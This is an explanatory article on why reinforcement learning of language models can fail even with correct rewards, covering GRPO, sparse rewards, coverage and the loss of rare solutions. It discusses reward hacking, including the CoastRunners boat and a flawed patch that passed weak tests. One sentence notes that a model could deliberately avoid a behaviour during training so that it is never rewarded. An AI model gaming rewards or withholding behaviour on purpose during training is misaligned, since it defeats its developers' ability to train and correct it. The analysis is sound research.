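# How reinforcement learning fails when the reward is correct

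## What a correct reward is and how training uses it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces some behaviour, an evaluator gives that behaviour a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour with high rewards more likely. The method became famous through game-playing programs. Companies now also use it late in the training of language models, to make them more helpful and better at mathematics and programming.

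Training can teach a system something its designers never wanted, even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a set order. Every reward it received in training was correct, but it trained beside a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. After training, the researchers swapped in a partner that visited them in the wrong order, and the agent followed it, losing points as it went.

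### Policies, evaluators and rewards

Researchers call the trained system a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action in each situation. In a board game, the situation is the position and the actions are moves. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the output is a whole reply. The language model before reinforcement learning is called the base model, and it has already learned a great deal from its training text.

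The evaluator may be a program, a person or another learned model. Ideally it would compute the ground truth reward, the score that exactly expresses what the designers want, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) points out that designers can rarely specify such a score. For qualities like helpfulness, they instead train a reward model to predict the ground truth reward, usually on comparisons in which a person or an AI system picked the better of two outputs. When a program can check the work, they use a verifiable reward, such as a match with a known answer, a proof checker's verdict or the result of a game.

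The Chinese company DeepSeek used both, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train its model R1-Zero, it used a program that compared the model's final answer to each maths problem with the known answer and ran the model's code for programming-competition problems against test cases. Replies with the required layout received a further reward of equal weight. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because it had found them easy to exploit at large scale. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For general requests, which no program can check, the later R1 model learned partly from a helpfulness reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 pairs of replies.

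A sparse reward gives credit only for full success, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. An outcome reward depends on the final result, and a process reward depends on the steps towards it. Apart from a reward for formatting, R1-Zero learned from a sparse outcome reward.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

Each round of training samples outputs from the current policy, and the evaluator scores them. An update then changes the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the better-scoring outputs more probable. The next round starts from the updated policy. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

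The updates try to increase this quantity:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot|q)}[R(q,o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a prompt from the training collection $D$, $o$ is an output that the policy $\pi$ produces for it, and $R(q,o)$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term inside the large brackets is the average reward on a prompt. The second term penalizes moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log[\pi(o|q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o|q)]$ over outputs from $\pi$, and is zero when the two policies agree.

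Developers use the penalty largely because evaluators make mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model learns from the reference policy's outputs and may be inaccurate far from them, so developers keep the new policy close to the reference. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the penalty protects the model's fluency. Liu and colleagues argue that rule-based checkers remove the concern about accuracy, which is truer of matching answers than of testing software. They set $\beta$ to zero, as do many other implementations, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a mathematical study of training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek kept a small penalty, with $\beta=0.001$, but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400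 steps, so R1-Zero could still drift far from its base model.

Nobody can average over every possible reply, so developers estimate the direction of improvement from samples. The usual tools are policy gradient methods, which make outputs that score above average more likely. They rest on an identity, written here for a single prompt and without the penalty:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(o)]=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

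The parameters are $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change them in to increase the expression after it most steeply. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the output. Training pushes the probability of each sampled output up if its reward is above the baseline and down if it is below, with a strength proportional to the gap.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, it gives output $i$ the advantage

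$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which takes the place of $R(o)-b$. The mean is the group's average reward and std is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that average. GRPO also has a clipping rule that restrains how far an output's probability moves in one update.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

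In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a general version of this. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the update equals the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average that favours the wrong ones. This multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, so the policy learns nothing from a unanimous group even if the checker marks every answer accurately. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they estimated that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous.

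Whether a policy's samples contain anything worth reinforcing is therefore a practical question, and researchers often measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown, and simply plugging in an estimate of it gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this over the problems:

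$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Their programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether base models were ready for reinforcement learning, because a policy that never samples a right answer has no reward to learn from. The starting policy's coverage is the probability it gives to good outputs.

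### What "correct" can mean

In the most demanding sense, a reward is correct only if it is right on every possible output. The rules of Go, for example, determine the winner of any finished game, however strange the play. The reward for the spheres was also correct in this sense, since the agent lost points for following the wrong partner.

A reward may also be right on every output that the policy produced in training and wrong on others. Those errors don't affect the trained policy, because training uses only the scores that the evaluator issued. Shang and colleagues proved a similar result for simplified policies with a single prompt. If two rewards differ only on outputs that are sufficiently improbable under the starting policy, the policies trained on them stay close together for a given length of training. So when an excellent output is that improbable, scoring it correctly helps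 little more than scoring it wrongly.

Finally, a reward may score the final answer correctly but not assess the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy reward worked this way, so a faulty derivation that reached the right number received the full accuracy reward. Shang and colleagues class such rewards as imperfect approximations of the ground truth. That classification holds if the designers wanted sound derivations, but if they cared only about answers, the score was the ground truth reward.

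Evidence about correct rewards is easy to misread without checking which of these senses of "correct" the reward meets. Experiments with game-playing agents often use rewards that are correct in the most demanding sense, while the rewards used to train language models on math are commonly correct only about the final answer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can score them so closely that learning almost stalls.

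### Telling these failures from specification gaming

DeepMind defines specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, contrast it with goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that agreed with a correct reward during training. This contrast leaves out many failures. For example, a policy that never finds the good behaviour may have failed to improve without learning a wrong goal.

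A broader test is whether a more accurate evaluator, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the failure. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets and did not finish the race. An evaluator that scored progress round the course would have given the circling a lower score, so this was specification gaming. A more accurate evaluator would not have prevented the failure of the agent with the spheres, because even a perfect one would have given the same rewards in training and produced the same agent.

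In the essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly proposed measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. This measure comes in degrees, which is realistic because the rewards and the network's own tendencies both contribute to everything a policy does. Asking about accuracy is narrower, but it is preferable here because some reward errors speed up learning, as Shang and colleagues proved. For instance, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from settling on it. Introducing such an error might make a failed training run succeed, but that would not show that the original reward was at fault.

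Software tests are a harder case. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can miss a bug that those inputs do not trigger. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on training a model to repair software, describes a case from its own reinforcement learning in which tests written by the model checked only one of the two places that needed checking, and a flawed patch earned the reward. Tests written by people also have gaps. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added stricter tests to the problems that Chen and colleagues had used, and measured success fell by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) names such gaps as a cause of reward hacking and of policies that get worse during training.

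By this criterion, then, a bug that the tests miss is usually specification gaming. The flawed program passed, the policy learned to write more like it, and fuller tests would have prevented that. This holds even though a program computed the reward without error. But suppose the tests had gaps and still scored every program sampled in training correctly, and the bug appeared only later, on an unfamiliar task. Fuller tests would have given the same scores, so the evaluator was not the cause. If the policy cannot yet write a bug-free program, fuller tests would turn its passes into failures, and a group of eight samples would all score zero and produce no update. The policy would no longer learn the bug, but it still could not write the program.

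### Where else to look for the cause

When a better evaluator would not have helped, the cause lies elsewhere in training, and the formula for $J$ suggests where to look. The inner average covers only outputs that the policy produces, so the good behaviour may never have been sampled. If it was sampled, the update may still have favoured something else. The outer average covers only the prompts in $D$, which may not include the situations that matter once people use the system. The policy $\pi$ may also be incapable of the behaviour.

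A further question is what the model learned from the rewards it received. $J$ does not determine the answer, because different rules for choosing outputs can earn the same reward in training. The agent with the spheres sampled the right route, learned it and was able to follow it. But training had not included an unreliable partner, and the agent had learned to follow whichever partner it had.

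## Good behaviour that is never sampled

When every output a policy samples fails, the policy barely changes. A perfect evaluator would have given some better output a high score, but that score can't affect the update because the policy never sampled that output.

### When every sample fails

When all eight samples fail, their rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still updates the policy, but only towards the reference. A different baseline would not help much either. With a fixed baseline of 0.1, for instance, the update would make the sampled wrong answers less likely, but the probability would shift to other outputs, nearly all of which are also wrong.

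By the same reasoning as for pass@k, a group of $G$ answers contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight and success rates of 0.48% and 3.52%, that gives

$$(1-0.0048)^8\approx 0.96,\qquad (1-0.0352)^8\approx 0.75$$

At the lower rate, about one group in 26 contains a success, and at the higher rate, one in four does. Groups of 64 would cut the share of groups with no success to 73% and 10%, but would require eight times as many samples.

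The first success matters a great deal. The multiplier on the update for a group with one success in eight is about two thirds as large as for a group with an even split, by the identity Bay and Yearick proved. The update makes the right answer more probable, so the next success comes sooner. A run can therefore show no progress for a long time and then improve quickly.

A flat reward at the start of training is hard to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, describes it as normal and not yet a failure, but also reports a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model and every group failed. Even a very long run can miss rare answers. R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million answers, so a kind of answer with a probability of one in 100 million would probably never have appeared.

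Hard training sets contain many such problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no sampled successes the "dead zone". It reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set, even with 16 attempts per problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its sampled answers were wrong. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since a weaker model fails more problems whatever the reason for its weakness.

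### Sparse rewards in video games

Researchers had met this problem earlier in video games, where a program computes the score exactly. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until reaching a key. Getting there requires climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and then a platform, taking another ladder, avoiding an enemy and climbing a third ladder. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN, an early game-playing network that explored by making occasional random moves, scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) notes that purely random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

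Another Atari game, Pitfall, is harder still. It has only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms, and many moves lose the player a few points (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019, *Go-Explore*). Standard algorithms learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. The reward was correct, and doing nothing scored higher than almost everything those agents had tried.

A common remedy was to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that agents trained this way abandon a promising area once the bonus nearby runs out, and that their random moves make them stray from the path when they try to return. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against about 11,500 for the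 best earlier methods. With added knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the character's position, it averaged almost 60,000 on Pitfall, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero under comparable conditions.

Go-Explore changed where the agent searched without changing how the game was scored. Its first version returned the agent to situations it had already reached by resetting the simulator, which is usually impossible in the physical world. The version in *First return, then explore* (2020) instead trained a policy to get back to those situations, and it beat human performance on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

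### Raising and lowering a base model's chances

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model's training text has already made some replies likely and others extremely rare. In August 2026 Clay and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing how likely a base model was to produce a particular output and then training it with reinforcement learning.

Their first task was to produce one exact string, an unpunctuated line from the film *Forrest Gump* beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". They used three versions of each of four models. They left the first unmodified, made the line more likely in the second by training it on film quotations, 20% of which were the target line, and made it less likely in the third by training it away from the line. The sparse reward was 1 for a reply containing the line, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and 0 for any other reply.

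The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after training with the sparse reward. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
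| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case. Its raised version learned the line perfectly, so the model could produce it and the algorithm could teach it. The unmodified version, with the same size and reward, never sampled a success. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly.

Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" with the sparse reward, but their table shows a 10.0% success rate after training, about twenty times its starting rate. If the table is right, the model was learning slowly, and the results look less like a strict threshold than they suggest.

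The next experiment used a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the target. This raised the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B to 7.0%. Qwen3-8B and the suppressed models stayed at 0%. Edit distance probably gives little useful signal for replies far from the target, because their scores depend mostly on chance similarities in length and spelling.

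The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but the pair (0, 0) is in both groups. The answer is therefore 117, and a solver who counts (0, 0) twice gets 118.

The sparse reward for this task was 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the overlap. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps were worth more to keep the policy from learning only the early ones. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 and an answer of 117 earned 1. Solutions lost credit if they repeated themselves or omitted the required answer format. The results for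 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 128 samples each, were as follows.

| Training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

With the sparse reward, the unmodified model improved from about 5 right answers in 128 to 13 (10.2%), a gain that may be partly due to chance. With the dense reward, it reached 92.2%, even though that reward was less accurate because it gave more than half marks to a wrong answer. This agrees with the proof by Shang and colleagues that some reward errors speed up learning, and it means that the sparse reward did not fail because it was inaccurate.

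These results come from a single problem, and the researchers already had its solution when they wrote the dense reward. They knew which intermediate steps were useful and even which mistake was most likely. Someone with that knowledge could also train the model on the solution directly, as the researchers did for the raised version. The experiment therefore does not show whether anyone could write such a reward for an unsolved problem.

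Clay and colleagues conclude that a good dense reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but their data support this only for starting rates of around half a percent and above. Where the measured rate was zero, the dense reward failed too. The starting rate isn't the only influence. With sparse rewards, a model that began at 3.52% mastered the film line, while one that began at 3.9% on the AIME problem barely improved.

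Under the dense reward, the suppressed model's average reward on the AIME problem rose to about 0.6, although it never answered 117. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But an answer of 118 also earns 0.6, so the partial credit may instead have led the model to settle on that near miss. A model could produce the same result as this suppression by deliberately avoiding a behaviour during training, because an evaluator can't reward what the model never does.

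### How the cost grows as good answers get rarer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a result about how fast the amount of training needed grows as good answers get rarer, which experiments on a few models cannot establish. They studied a simplified language model whose responses consist of $N$ tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), each chosen from $k$ options. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which gets an outcome reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.

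In their linear model, the network's internal features stay fixed and training changes only the weights that turn them into a score for each possible next token. They also assume that some choice of weights scores the correct next token at least a margin $\gamma$ above every alternative whenever the preceding tokens are correct.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient can then raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ after scoring roughly this many responses, leaving out logarithmic factors:

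$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of draws needed to get the correct response. If $\alpha$ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, this term becomes 10,000 times larger. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved that no other way of learning from outcome rewards can do substantially better in the worst case.

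The same reasoning applies to a collection of prompts. To bring the average error below $\varepsilon$, the policy must learn to answer all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of them. The number of scored responses this requires depends on how likely the base model is to answer correctly near that cut-off, which is called the likelihood quantile. If the base model does no better than guessing there, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$ and the number of scored responses grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

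Solving this problem with more pretraining can require a lot of data. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ by itself is also no better at the cut-off than guessing.

In this theorem, a process reward shows after each token whether the response is correct so far. This reduces the number of scored attempts needed to find the response from about $k^N$ to about $N\times k$. Similarly, a combination lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, but 40 tries would be enough if each wheel clicked at its correct digit.

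Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrated the difference using artificial data with $N = 128$ and $k = 32$, so $k^N$ is about $10^{193}$ and $N\times k$ is 4,096. The base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ for four of the 32 prompt types. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples each improved none of those four, but training with process rewards raised their average.

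The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real systems. A real maths problem usually has many acceptable derivations, and their probabilities add up, so the chance of a correct answer may be far higher than the chance of any one response. Real networks also change their internal features as they train, and progress on one problem often helps with another. The process reward in the theorem is always right, so something must already be able to recognize every correct beginning. The theorem gives a good reason to expect rare answers to be very hard to learn, but it can't be used to predict how hard they will be for a particular model.

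Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separated two costs: how many outputs the evaluator must score, and how many the learner must draw from the model to find outputs worth scoring. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy $\pi^*$ increases the probability of any output:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

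Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty. If the base model gives an output a probability of one in a million and $\pi^*$ gives it one half, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

They proved that, in the worst case, the number of draws must grow at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on the penalty and the number of features. The only exception is an algorithm that scores a sizeable share of all possible outputs. In the proof, one good output is hidden among the rest. An algorithm can either search blindly through settings of the weights, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of features, or sample from the base model until the hidden output turns up.

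The number of scored outputs need not grow in this way. This is compatible with the result of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu because the rewards differ. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of an output's features, so the scores of mediocre outputs help to locate better ones, whereas a wrong answer reveals almost nothing when every wrong answer scores 0. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses this linear structure. It draws many outputs from the base model and, in its first phase, scores only those sufficiently unlike the ones it has already scored. Exploring token by token can reduce the number of draws as well, under a further assumption about the form of the best policy.

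Coverage comes from pretraining, and the usual measure of pretraining can be a poor guide to it. That measure, cross-entropy, is an average of how well a model predicts text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proposed looking at the rare cases that an average can hide. For a reference distribution $\pi$ that contains good responses and a model $\hat\pi$, they define the coverage profile as

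$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $N$ is now a number of attempts. This is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a small value is good. They proved that a small value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best one. In their experiments on searching graphs, the average fit to the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

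They did not prove the same for methods such as GRPO, for which they call the need for coverage "less well understood". The later experiments by Clay and colleagues and the lower bounds for outcome rewards support this need, though only for sparse rewards.

### Finding a first success

The simplest remedy is to draw more answers, but this takes much more compute and does not always work. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, trained a Qwen3-4B model on maths problems with different numbers of answers per group. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.4% with 8 answers to 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, then fell to 45.1% with 64.

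NudgeRL adds a short strategy hint, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some of the attempts. Another language model writes the hints beforehand and does not have to solve the problem. A hint may make a rare answer common, and an extra training term then teaches the model to give the successful answers without the hint. With groups of eight attempts, NudgeRL reached 48.9%, using about a third of the computation of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. Hints picked at random worked better than the hints ranked best, which suggests that variety mattered more than the quality of each hint.

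Dense rewards, a natural remedy after the AIME result, need a source of information about which steps are good. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Initially, the model never found the right path. Ordinary training failed, as did a method designed to encourage varied answers and two that score individual steps.

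The two step-scoring methods estimate the value of a step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes. If no continuation succeeds, every step gets the same estimate, and the dense reward carries no more information than the sparse one. Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models write the continuations for one of the methods. About half the steps, or slightly more, received useful scores, but the policy collapsed into repeating characters. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the policy.

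The dense rewards that worked for Clay and colleagues, and the process rewards in the theorem, contained knowledge of the solution from outside the policy. A reward estimated from the policy's own successes still requires the policy to succeed sometimes.

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they mixed in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. The model learned those first and then the hard ones, with the same algorithm and only an outcome reward. Some easier graphs instead led the model to learn habits that didn't help on the hard ones. With two-branch graphs, it often learned to check just two branches before answering. With paths of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up directly and never learned to backtrack.

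Other remedies move the starting point closer to success. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* starts each game from a carefully chosen moment in a recorded human game. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does something similar for language models by supplying the beginning of a reference solution, which let the model learn from many problems in the dead zone.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in three rounds. In each round they chose about 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a stronger model's worked solutions, and then applied ordinary GRPO to a wider set of problems. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The method needs a stronger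 model that can already solve the chosen problems.

### Can reinforcement learning add anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything that its base model lacked. Sceptics argue that it mostly makes existing solutions more likely. One reason they give is that base models often match their trained versions when given enough attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens in an answer account for the gain from training. Training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone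 recovered 35%.

The base model therefore already had most of the ability to carry out a solution. But Zhang and colleagues also found that training had done more than make the base model's likely outputs even likelier. A sampling method that favours those outputs gave no consistent gain on AIME. And when they used the base model's top choice at the points where the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's choices.

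Results on unfamiliar problems are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved individual mathematical skills, for example from 6% to 22% on pattern matching, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new solution strategy. Training on two skills separately did not reliably teach a model to combine them.

Other experiments found more transfer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than any in training, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. The models apparently did this by reusing solutions to smaller parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. The model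 trained without pairs already solved many of those chains, so this is better evidence that training strengthened an existing skill than that it created a new one.

Part of the disagreement is about what "absent" means. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, however small, so almost no output is strictly impossible. Sampling cannot prove that a solution is absent either, because a model that fails 10,000 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.03%. A complete solution may also be extremely rare even though each of its parts is common. After training with the dense reward, Clay and colleagues' model solved the AIME problem by routes that differed from the solution they had written, apparently by joining partial steps it could already produce.

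Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than select among complete solutions the base model already samples. The graph-search model went from no successes to solving the task without seeing a worked solution. But it also had easier graphs on which it could succeed, and what it learned there carried over to the harder ones. There is much less evidence that a language model can learn a strategy from outcome rewards alone when no easier, rewarded task leads to it.

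## Updates that lose rare solutions or distort the score

Training can also make a correct solution rarer. Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, and the checker gives either one a reward of 1. The policy produces the common solution half the time, the rare one 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A group of eight samples misses the rare solution with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%, and nearly all of those groups contain the common one. Updating on such a group makes the common solution more likely and, because probabilities must add up to one, the rare solution less likely.

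### How groups miss rare solutions

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the total probability of correct answers, $\tau$ the probability of the rare correct ones and $G$ the group size. The probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the policy, but misses the rare solutions is

$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G$$

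The first term is the chance that no sample is a rare solution. The other two subtract the cases where the samples are all right or all wrong. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.51 and $\tau$ is 0.01, which gives 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The common group size of eight is close to the worst case here, because very small groups are often all right or all wrong and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

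They also followed the probabilities through one update, using a simplified policy that picks from a fixed list of answers. Each answer $i$ has a score $z_i$, and a higher score means a higher probability $p_i$. With learning rate $\eta$, the update changes the score by

$$\Delta z_i=\frac{\eta}{G}\,p_i\,(R_i-S)$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $S$ is the combined probability of the correct answers that appeared in the group. $R_i$ is the reward, counted as 0 for any answer that did not appear. If the group contained only the common solution and wrong answers, $S$ is 0.5. Without the factor $\eta/G$, the common solution's score rises by $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$. The rare solution's score falls by $0.01\times0.5=0.005$ because its reward is counted as 0, even though it is correct.

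Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that the exact optimum of average reward minus the KL penalty makes correct answers more likely whenever the base model gives them any probability. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, so common and rare solutions would keep their proportions. The loss of rare solutions comes from learning from small samples rather than from the objective itself. Without the penalty, the average reward is the same whichever correct solution the policy settles on, so the objective does not favor keeping the rare ones.

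Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose for every group size, but with intermediate group sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

Competition between solutions to the same problem can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, a language model was trained on mazes in which only one path earned the reward, and its success rate within many attempts still dropped. Zhou's account can explain this drop. All problems share the same network, so updates on easier problems can make the answer to a hard one less likely, and the hard problem's own groups contain no successes that would make that answer more likely again.

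### Giving less weight to easy groups

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group of $G$ answers by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of right answers and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. A group with one right answer in eight keeps 94% of its update, and a group with seven keeps 35%. This weakens the updates that mostly reinforce common solutions, but it does not help the policy find rare ones.

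The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for the model Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

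Pass@256 dips with groups of eight and recovers with groups of 32, as the formula suggests. F-GRPO does about as well as GRPO with groups of 32 while drawing a quarter of the samples. Plyusov and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, and it raised average pass@256 in all of them, by a mean of 3.9 points.

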